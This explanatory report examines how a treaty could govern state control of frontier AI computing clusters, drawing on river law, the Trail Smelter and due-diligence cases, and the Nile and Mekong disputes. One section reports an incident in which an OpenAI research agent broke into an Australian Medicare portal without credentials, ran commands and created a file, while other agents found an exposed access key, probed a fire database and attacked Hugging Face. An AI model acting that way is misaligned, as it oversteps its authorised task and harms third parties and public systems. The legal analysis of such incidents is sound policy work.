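# Designing treaties on state control of large AI computing clusters that affect other states

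## How control of AI computing in one state affects others

A treaty on state control of large AI computing clusters would govern the facilities where companies train and run the most capable AI systems. It would settle who may use these facilities, within what limits they run and when a state may have them switched off. No such treaty exists. The case for one is that a few states host these facilities or supply their chips, while people in many other states depend on the services or are harmed when someone misuses them. Rivers have long posed a similar problem. A state that builds a dam controls the water that reaches farms and towns downstream, and governments have responded with joint commissions, payments between neighbours and rules on giving notice. Ideas for a compute treaty come largely from analogy with these river agreements, or from proposals that no state has yet tried.

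### What a frontier cluster is

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and rate a chip by how many it performs per second (FLOP/s). Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, whose H100 of 2023 has become a common yardstick. The H100-equivalent of a set of other chips is the number of H100s that would match their total performance. The usual method, given in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is to divide each chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's. The result is a rough guide, since a chip that excels at one task may do much worse at another.

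A frontier cluster is a set of linked AI chips large enough to train or run the most capable models of its time. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes 2026) explains how the chips depend on the network, power supply and cooling around them. Cruzes works for the network equipment maker Ciena but writes in a personal capacity. Training spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that have to keep in step, so the links between them must be very fast. Working in step also makes the chips' demand for electricity rise and fall together, in swings that strain the local grid. The electricity turns into heat, which air cannot carry away beyond roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Operators then turn to liquid cooling, and a plan for more chips may fail for lack of a water permit. All this makes a training job hard to move. Inference is easier to move, but it has to stay fairly near its users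 because distance adds delay. A cluster also includes its operator, the company that runs the site from day to day and can admit or shut out customers.

The largest AI data centres now draw as much electricity as a city; San Diego draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at 824 MW. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment. It expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top sites is uncertain. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has the most computing capacity, probably about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This figure is calculated from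 Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, an amount that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at 7% of Colossus 2. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months.

Epoch AI counts a group of buildings with AI chips as one data centre if they have a common owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, even if no network joins them. Many customers may share such a site. A data centre is therefore not always a single cluster, and its published size is an upper limit on the size of any cluster inside it.

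### Where the clusters stand

Most of this capacity is in the United States. Customs records and Chinese production data suggest that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which published the estimate in October 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly found that the United States had almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in May 2025, but it considers the lead fragile because grid capacity and local opposition are slowing American projects while Gulf states try to attract developers with energy and capital. China's share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate that would equal about a third of the country's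 total compute.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) produced the first systematic map of public cloud computing for AI worldwide in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023, they checked the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies and listed every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres from which customers can rent computing. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions, in 30 countries, had GPUs. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries offered chips good enough for training AI models, a group they named the Compute North. Another 13 countries, the Compute South, had only older chips suited to running models. The remaining countries, the Compute Desert, had no public cloud GPUs.

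The study counted GPU regions but not the number of chips in each, a significant omission. It found 27 regions in China and 22 in the United States, but eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands. It also left out Google's own chips and the clusters that companies build for their own use.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later Oxford census of nine cloud providers, which found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of them able to support training. The United States has 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil is the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with old GPUs. Either the cloud companies withdrew those chips or the later census stopped counting them. Either way, there is no sign that AI chips are spreading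 to more countries simply with time.

### Territory, operator and chips

A state has only partial control over an AI computing cluster on its territory. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, distinguishes three things: the compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that sell the chips. Each gives a different government some control over the same cluster.

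A state has the strongest claim to control a computing cluster when the cluster is on its territory. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, and its police can enter the data center. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it.

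*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates data centres outside the United States. Its authors asked an AI search tool the same question about data centre projects in each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had listed 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Because few projects publish chip numbers, the paper uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. Only 11% of projects had a confirmed operator from the host country, even though many of these governments had presented local data centres as a path to digital sovereignty.

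Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% puts 76% of global compute within potential reach of US law. This is a rough approximation, as they acknowledge. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and some of the missing operators may be American. China under-reports its projects, which inflates the American share, and the data predate the building boom of the last two years. A legal claim also does not guarantee control. If the host state orders a company to keep serving a customer and the company's home state orders it to stop, the outcome depends on which state can enforce its order, what agreements exist between the two, and which government the company is more willing to defy.

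Chip supply is even more concentrated. Every AI project on the list whose GPUs Richardson and colleagues could identify uses an American design. Nvidia designs most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only producer of the machines that print the most advanced ones, so "the supplier" may be several states at once. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that chip production has become the binding constraint on new clusters this year and that the shortage gives the US government more leverage. There is little alternative supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The "sovereign" packages that American technology firms now sell to foreign governments do not remove the dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that they increase domestic control in some respects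 but often just rearrange the reliance on the seller.

A cluster's owner and its user may also be different companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. For instance, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A treaty that bound only owners would not cover many of the people who decide what a cluster does.

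### State H, State D and State S

In a hypothetical case, the host state, H, has a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips that draws about 150 MW. The supplier state, S, provides the chips. The affected state, D, has no comparable cluster, and its hospitals and banks rely on AI services that run on the one in H. The term "affected state" also covers states that buy nothing from a cluster but are exposed to harm from it. A private company operates the site. It may be based in H, S or a fourth state, and its location affects who can give it orders. Upstream control is the power of H or S to decide whether, for whom and within what limits the cluster runs.

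The size of H's cluster is realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the earlier Colossus at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip. The nearest real match may be Horinger, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents and runs on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026); its Chinese chips need more power for the same work. H's cluster would have matched the world's largest in September 2024. Today it is about a twelfth the size of the largest and probably too small to train the next leading model, but D's hospitals and banks depend on it just as much.

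### Four routes across a border

H's decisions affect D most obviously when D loses access to the cluster. H may order the operator to stop serving foreigners, or ration power in a heatwave and cut foreign customers first. S's decisions take effect more slowly because the installed chips keep working, but S can withhold replacements until the cluster falls behind. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew on banking networks to develop the idea that whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies this idea to compute. D can make its stored data unreadable to outsiders by encrypting it under its own keys, as S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* explains, but encryption cannot restore a hospital's service after a cutoff.

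The damage from a cut-off depends on how quickly D can switch to another operator, and during a chip shortage other operators may have no spare capacity. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects states to seek leverage of their own, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market, as a deterrent. It adds that a state may be able to use such leverage only once before the providers find other partners. A small state may have no such leverage, and it would benefit more from a standing right to notice and continued service than from a threat it could carry out only once.

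D can also be harmed by what runs on the cluster, even if it is not a customer. Someone might rent capacity in H and use an AI model to break into a bank in D, or a model pursuing a task set by its developer might go beyond its instructions and do the same. The means of preventing this are in H. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a host could demand an audit of algorithms and data before it allows training to start, and operators could keep records of who used how much computing and when. D has no authority to require either. It may not even know which cluster the attack came from, and the person who gave the order may be in a fourth state. The Australian Medicare incident, covered with the law on a host's existing duties, is a real case that raises these questions.

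H can also set D back by gaining a lead in military or economic power, without cutting off or attacking anyone. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites the RAND researcher Lennart Heim for the view that a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time." Supplier states can shift such a lead with a single decision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That article argues for keeping US export controls, so its estimate comes from one side of an ongoing dispute. Heim's own title acknowledges that Chinese models are closing the gap, so a lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in models. This effect on D is real but hard to address in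 a treaty, because D's loss is relative, H may have broken no rule, and few leading states would sign away an advantage they are spending so much to build.

The remaining route is physical, through shared water, power grids and air. If H and D share an electricity grid, swings in the cluster's demand could disturb supply in D. If they share a river basin, H's use of water for cooling may leave less downstream. Generating extra power for 150 MW of chips may also send pollution over the border. These effects are harder to measure than to describe. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines 247 AI data centre projects announced between 2018 and 2025 and attributes to them 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.78 billion litres of water in first-year "leakage" across borders. It claims that these volumes meet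 the legal threshold for significant transboundary harm.

That claim needs caution. The preprint gives a median difference between sites of 348 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but even a coal plant emits only about one, so the unit is presumably grams. With that correction, the carbon total still implies some 17 times as much electricity as the water total does. The difference between medians and totals could explain only part of that gap. More importantly, the figures compare the effects of building in one country rather than another, and carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so neither total shows damage by one cluster to the state next door. The preprint's finding on disclosure may be more useful. Fewer than one in five of the companies publish emissions for individual projects, and only 7% report water use. Without such records, D could show that H's cluster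 plausibly caused harm, but would struggle to show how much.

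## What a host state already owes other states

Customary international law, the set of rules that states follow because they regard them as binding even without a treaty, already limits what H may do with its cluster. The most relevant rule here is the no-harm rule, which requires H to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other states. Courts developed it in disputes about smoke, sea mines and river pollution, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers damage done over a network. The no-harm rule probably gives D no right to keep using the cluster.

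### From absolute sovereignty to equitable use

River law started from two incompatible claims. Upstream states held that sovereignty let them do as they liked with the water on their territory, while downstream states held that it entitled them to the river's full natural flow. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Rivers*, trace both claims to the same idea of absolute sovereignty, which could not settle a dispute between neighbours because it supported both sides.

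In 1894, Mexico complained that American farmers were taking so much water from the Rio Grande that communities near Ciudad Juárez might not survive. Judson Harmon, the US Attorney General, advised his government that it had absolute sovereignty within its own territory and owed Mexico only what it had agreed to. Lawyers still call this position the Harmon Doctrine. American diplomats had sought negotiations well before Harmon gave his opinion, however, and in a 1906 treaty the United States promised Mexico 60,000 acre-feet of water a year (about 74 million cubic metres). In return, Mexico gave up its legal claims over the diversions.

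Courts took a similar middle course. In 1907, the US Supreme Court held that Kansas and Colorado had equal rights, which called for an "equitable division" of the Arkansas River. In 1931, it held that New York could not destroy the interests of downstream states by cutting off the Delaware River's water, although it had the physical power to do so, and that New Jersey could not insist on an undiminished river. These cases are weaker precedents for sovereign states because both arose inside a federation with a court above the two sides. In 1939, Italy's Court of Cassation went further and applied equitable principles between Italy and France, although it decided in favour of the Italian firm whose power station France opposed.

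The UN Watercourses Convention of 1997 put this compromise into a general treaty. Under Article 5, each state must use an international river in an equitable and reasonable manner. Article 6 lists factors to weigh, including how many people depend on the water, existing uses, effects on other states and whether a comparable alternative exists. Under Article 7, states must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to others on the river. If a state causes such harm anyway, it must try to end or reduce it, with due regard to Articles 5 and 6. An upstream state may therefore lawfully cause some harm if its use as a whole is equitable. Governments argued for years about whether Article 5 or Article 7 should prevail, and the final wording slightly favors equitable use.

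China voted against the convention, and neither China nor the United States has joined it. The rule of equitable use still binds both states as customary law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) relied on that rule in 1997, when it found that Czechoslovakia had unlawfully diverted the Danube at Hungary's expense. But the convention and the customary rule apply only to water, so H owes D no equitable share of computing unless the two agree on one.

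### The smelter at Trail

Harm from what runs on a cluster is closer to pollution than to a shortage of water, and the leading case on pollution is the Trail Smelter arbitration. A Canadian company ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about 11 kilometres from the US border. In the 1920s it built two chimneys about 125 metres tall and increased production. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. In 1928, the two governments referred the dispute to the International Joint Commission, which they had set up to deal with shared waters. In 1931, the commission proposed that Canada pay $350,000 for damage up to the end of that year. The fumes continued, and in 1935 Canada agreed by treaty to pay this sum and to let a three-member tribunal decide on later damage and on how the smelter should run.

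The tribunal awarded a further $78,000 in 1938 and gave its final decision in 1941. *Transboundary harm*, from the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, quotes the central holding that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to injure another state, or people and property there, by fumes. The word "permit" matters for AI because a private company ran the smelter, as private companies run most clusters. The tribunal limited the rule to cases of serious consequence in which clear and convincing evidence established the injury.

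The tribunal let Canada keep the smelter open under a permanent operating regime, which it imposed after its technical advisers had tested different ways of running the smelter for about three years. Instruments recorded wind, turbulence and sulphur dioxide concentration. The hourly limit on sulphur emissions varied with the weather, the time of day and the season. During the growing season, if the instruments read 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods and the wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. If the air was too still to disperse the smoke, the company had to stop emissions altogether. It could return to normal once the reading had stayed at or below 0.2 parts per million for an hour.

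Canada still had to pay if damage occurred despite these limits, and it had to contribute up to $7,500 a year to the United States' cost of investigating. From 1943, either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a panel of scientists would decide. This is a useful model for drafters because the parties knew in advance which reading would trigger which cut, and they could revise the numbers without negotiating a new treaty. However, the regime worked because a single instrument could measure the harmful gas, whereas a cluster's power meter can't show whether a job is harmful.

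Lawyers disagree about how strict the rule from Trail is. The toolkit describes liability for transboundary harm as independent of fault, so a state might have to pay even if it broke no rule. The Trail award only weakly supports this view, because Canada had largely conceded liability before the tribunal met. In later cases, international courts have usually asked whether the state took enough care.

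### What due diligence demands

The standard of care is due diligence. A state must make a reasonable effort in proportion to the risk, and it does not break the rule merely because harm occurs. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn two British warships that struck mines in its waters, because it found that Albania must have known about the mines. The court stated that states have a general duty not to allow their territory "knowingly" to be used for acts against the rights of others. This duty is not limited to environmental harm, which makes it useful for AI, but it depends on what the host knew.

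In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that a mill in Uruguay was discharging waste into the river the two countries share. The ICJ held in 2010 that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental damage across its border. The state must pass suitable laws, enforce them against private operators, and assess the likely effects of a risky project before it starts. However, Argentina failed to prove that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully. A year later, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard rises with the risk and with new scientific knowledge. Precautions that were adequate for a cluster in 2023 may therefore not be enough for a much larger one today.

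In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ described the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as customary law that binds all states, including those outside the climate treaties. It called for a stringent standard because the threat is so serious. Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. States must regulate private emitters, use the best available science, take precautions under uncertainty and cooperate. States with greater means must do more. The Court also accepted that a state can breach its duty even when many others contribute to the same harm, but compensation still requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm.

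Advisory opinions do not bind states, although governments and courts give them considerable weight. If the same standard applied to AI, H would have to know which large clusters it hosts, require operators to assess dangerous uses, check that operators follow its rules and act quickly when it learns of a problem. That is an inference from cases about mines, mills and greenhouse gases. None of these cases sets a limit on cluster size or a schedule for inspections.

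### Whether states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability and that most experts who warn of the danger do not call it likely. They derive a duty to regulate AI development from the precautionary principle combined with the right to life. Under the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is grave or irreversible. The right to life requires governments to protect people from threats by private parties as well as to refrain from killing.

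Both steps are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. In its 2025 opinion, the ICJ used precaution to interpret other rules and to help define due diligence, a more modest role than a free-standing duty to regulate. It is also unclear whose lives H must protect under the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that states must control activities on their territory that directly and foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad, with foreseeability judged by a standard of reasonableness. Its interpretations are not binding, and the United States has long resisted applying the main civil rights treaty beyond its borders.

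The no-harm rule also supports a similar conclusion. Extinction would clearly be significant harm, but it is less clear that it is foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A survey of opinion cannot establish a probability, but due diligence also takes account of severity, so the survey may be enough to require H to investigate the danger. It would be much harder to derive a duty to stop a particular training run. Causation is also difficult to establish, because a company might train a model in H and someone might then copy it to a cluster elsewhere and misuse it there. H's failure to regulate would then be one cause among several.

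A government that rejects any such duty can cite the Lotus case of 1927. After a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, Turkey prosecuted a French officer. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, found no rule against the prosecution and declared that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed." Criddle and Fox-Decent see the same principle in Harmon's opinion on the Rio Grande. The ICJ supported the principle in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), when it held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments. A host could argue on the same basis that it may build as much computing power as it likes.

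This argument is strong against the claim that international law bans frontier clusters, since neither custom nor any general treaty contains such a ban, but it does not remove the duty of care. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states, even though it could not find a complete ban on using those weapons. H may therefore build the cluster but must take care over how it runs. Druzin and colleagues are probably right that a state may not ignore a catastrophic danger altogether, but the law they rely on is too vague to establish what H must do about it.

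### Damage without physical effects

Most of the harm that a cluster could do to D would be digital or economic. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm, but they cover only harm with physical consequences. According to the toolkit, this excludes purely monetary or socio-economic damage. The articles would not apply if an AI agent emptied bank accounts in D without causing physical damage. If the agent damaged a power station's turbines, the harm would be physical, though the commission did not have software in mind when it drafted the articles.

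The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that a cyber operation can cause transboundary harm without damaging objects or injuring anyone. But the manual is not a treaty, and the duty of due diligence it describes covers only serious consequences that affect a right of the other state. The host generally has to act once it knows of an operation, but it has no duty to monitor its networks in advance. Governments are more cautious. A UN norm calls on states not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but the norm is voluntary, and the United Kingdom has cited this as a sign that no binding rule yet exists.

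AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy these agents on their territory. The law is uncertain enough to justify that qualifier. A treaty could remove the uncertainty with a clause listing the kinds of digital damage for which the parties accept a duty of care.

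### The Medicare portal

If D complained today, much would be in doubt, as a real incident shows. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes how, in June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI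 found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

The agent entered the portal on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, calculates that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to report it. OpenAI emailed the report to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but promised to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

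Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November but did not release its findings. Much of the public account therefore depends on OpenAI, and parts of it remain uncertain. Ministers at first described the agents' visits to other government sites as normal. TechRadar reports that OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also found an exposed access key for a Victorian health system and probed a fire database in New South Wales. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news story, claims that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, which would explain why there was no prosecution but would not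 show that the conduct was legal.

Whether any state broke international law can only be inferred. One would first have to identify the host state, and it remains unclear where the agent's computing took place. OpenAI is an American company, but it may have run this job in another country. If the chips were in the United States, the US government would be responsible for both the territory and the company. If they were elsewhere, the duty under the no-harm rule would fall mainly on another state, and Australia would have to argue that the United States also owed it care because of its authority over OpenAI. Just Security points out that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, so in either case Australia would have to show that the host's own lack of care allowed the intrusion.

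The harm was probably too small to count as significant. Richard Marles, Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and a state would struggle to prove significant harm after its own minister had said this. It is also doubtful that a host state could have foreseen the harm in June. Foreseeability became easier to show in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because a host state could then see that such agents might break into outside systems. Better precautions were possible. In October, an OpenAI executive told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had enabled it to report another intrusion to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI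 y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

On the facts reported so far, a claim against any state would probably fail. Australia would have a better case if an agent stopped Medicare payments for a week and the host state, knowing about the earlier incidents, had still required no safeguards. Australia has turned to its own law instead. It plans to make incident reports mandatory and may make it an offence to fail to prevent harm by AI. It can enforce such rules against a company that does business in Australia, but they give it no right to inspect a cluster abroad.

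### Refusing service to foreigners

Custom gives D even less protection if H cuts off its access, as has already happened to users of American models. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, by Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could tell roughly where its users were but not what citizenship they held, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Australian researchers and clinicians lost access without warning. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) also describes the episode as a forced withdrawal. Some experts questioned whether export controls cover remote use of a model that stays in the United States, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues expect the government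 would change the regulations if it lost on that point.

Even if the order had exceeded the government's powers under American law, it would probably not have broken the no-harm rule. That rule concerns harm that leaves a state's territory, such as smoke or a computer intrusion. When H refuses service, nothing harmful crosses the border, and D loses something that H's cluster had been producing. River law restricts an upstream state that holds water back because the river would otherwise flow into its neighbour's territory, and D has no similar natural claim to computing. The Tallinn experts' broad view of harm does not help D either, since a refusal to sell is not a cyber operation. If patients died because a hospital lost its AI service, D might invoke the right to life, but it would need a court to extend that right to a foreign supplier's decision to stop selling.

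Trade law adds little to H's obligations. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans on goods, including chips, but allow broad exceptions for national security. For services, governments have mostly promised to admit foreign suppliers to their own markets, which does not oblige them to keep supplying customers abroad. D could also claim that H was using the cut-off to coerce it, since international law forbids coercive interference in another state's affairs, but the 1986 Nicaragua case weakens that claim. The ICJ found that US economic measures against Nicaragua, including a trade embargo, did not breach the customary rule against intervention. It held that a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it.

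Nicaragua had such a treaty, an agreement on friendship, commerce and navigation signed with the United States in 1956, and the Court found that the embargo violated it. D's hospitals and banks would need a similar written commitment from H, and one from S to keep replacement chips arriving.

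## How far the comparison with rivers and dams holds

Egypt and the countries of the lower Mekong are in a similar position to D. They depend on water that passes through a neighbour's dams, and they have no binding agreement on how the neighbour runs those dams. Their experience suggests how much protection D could expect from general principles alone. It is a less reliable guide to what a compute treaty should contain because, unlike river water, chips are manufactured and trained models can be copied.

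### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011, about 14 kilometres from its border with Sudan, to generate electricity. The reservoir holds 74 billion cubic metres, close to the 84 billion that flow down the whole Nile in an average year. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* reports a speech in which President El-Sisi said Egypt gets more than 98% of its renewable water from the river. Sudan, which lies between Ethiopia and Egypt, worries about sudden effects on its own dams.

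Krentz (2024), in *The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam*, traces the legal claims to the Nile's water through three treaties. In 1902, Ethiopia's emperor promised not to build anything that would "arrest" the Blue Nile's flow without the agreement of Britain and Sudan. In 1929, Britain accepted an Egyptian veto over upstream projects. In 1959, Egypt and Sudan divided the river between themselves, with 55.5 billion cubic metres a year for Egypt, 18.5 billion for Sudan and 10 billion for losses. These amounts add up to the full 84 billion, leaving nothing for Ethiopia, which supplies over 86% of the water by its own government's count.

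Ethiopia rejects the treaties of 1929 and 1959 because it did not sign them, and it reads the 1902 treaty as banning only a complete blockage of the river. Krentz agrees that the later two do not bind Ethiopia but argues that the dam breaks the 1902 treaty. The Amharic text of that treaty weakens this argument because it leaves out Sudan.

The three governments tried to get past these claims with Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan's *Agreement on Declaration of Principles* (2015). They accepted equitable use and a duty to take all appropriate measures against significant harm, promised data for joint studies, and gave the downstream states priority in buying the dam's electricity. They postponed the most important matter, the rules for filling the reservoir and for running the dam each year, which they were to agree on within 15 months of the start of the studies. Even then, the dam's owner could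 adjust the annual rules "from time to time". Mediation required a joint request, so any one of the three could prevent it.

Brookings' *The limits of the new “Nile Agreement”* (2015) noted that the declaration covered only the dam and did not settle how to share the Nile. Tawfik's *The Declaration of Principles on Ethiopia’s Renaissance Dam* (2015) reported that Egyptian experts disagreed about the declaration from the start. Some saw a breakthrough, while others thought Egypt had lost because the text did not clearly mention its historical rights.

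The three states never agreed on the rules. Talks hosted by the United States broke down in 2020. Ethiopia began filling the reservoir that July, finished in October 2024 and opened the dam in September 2025. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, Egypt's water minister blames Ethiopia for refusing to sign the text negotiated in Washington and says that Egypt has decided to stop negotiating.

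In January 2026, President Trump offered to mediate again. His letter, quoted in allAfrica's *Trump puts GERD at 'top' of his 'agenda'*, proposed guaranteed water releases for Egypt and Sudan during droughts, while Ethiopia would generate power and could sell some of it to them. Both downstream states welcomed the offer, but Africanews' *Egypt and Sudan welcome US offer to resume mediation* (2026) reports that they want a binding agreement and Ethiopia will accept only guidelines. Egypt and Sudan repeated their demand for a binding agreement on 2 November, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights*. Less than two weeks later, Ethiopia's water minister said the dam does no harm and gives both neighbours more water in dry seasons, in an interview carried by Pan-African News Wire's *GERD Proves Ethiopia’s Ability to Overcome Future Water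 Development Challenges* (2026).

Egypt and Ethiopia disagree less about the size of the drought threshold than about whether it should be binding. According to *Ethiopia, Egypt, and the Nile*, a JURIST commentary by a researcher in Cairo, Egypt wants a binding threshold of 39 billion cubic metres a year, while Ethiopia has often referred to about 35 billion but resists any fixed obligation. The commentary adds that Egypt would struggle to prove harm because the three states have no shared monitoring and use different models of the river. D would have the same difficulty if only H held the cluster's records.

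Timing also matters for D. Egypt had the most bargaining power before the dam was finished, when Ethiopia still had reason to want Egypt's consent. Once the reservoir was full, Ethiopia had its electricity without an agreement. The dam took 14 years to build, and the three governments still failed to agree on its operating rules in that time. A company can build a large cluster in a year or two, so D would need to agree on operating rules with H before construction starts.

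### China's dams on the upper Mekong

China runs a series of hydropower dams on the Lancang, its stretch of the Mekong, which supplies about 16% of the river's annual flow. China declined to join the Mekong River Commission, which Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam set up in 1995. In 2016, it founded a separate forum, Lancang-Mekong Cooperation, that includes all six countries on the river.

China now shares more data than it used to. On 19 November 2026, the six countries agreed to exchange readings from 24 measuring stations, two of them in China, as VietnamPlus' *Reunión Ministerial de Lancang-Mekong promueve la cooperación* reports. They will share the readings in real time, according to Báo Mới's *Sáu quốc gia Mekong-Lan Thương thống nhất tăng cường chia sẻ*.

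A river gauge shows how much water is passing, but downstream states also need to know what the dam operators will do next. In 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *China, Mekong states boost data sharing to close ‘gap of uncertainty’*, the head of the commission's secretariat listed the information that was missing: the amount of water entering, stored in and leaving each key dam, the year's operating plan, and earlier warning of emergencies or unusual operations. Vietnam was still asking for reservoir data and advance notice at the November meeting. It asked again at the commission's own council the next day, according to VietnamPlus' *Mekong River cooperation strengthened to safeguard regional water security* (2026).

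The commission cannot order any dam to change its schedule, as Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) points out, so the outcome depends on the goodwill of upstream states. Vietnam has reason to worry because its government expects seawater to push 90 to 125 kilometres inland in the coming dry season, in a delta where about 17 million people live.

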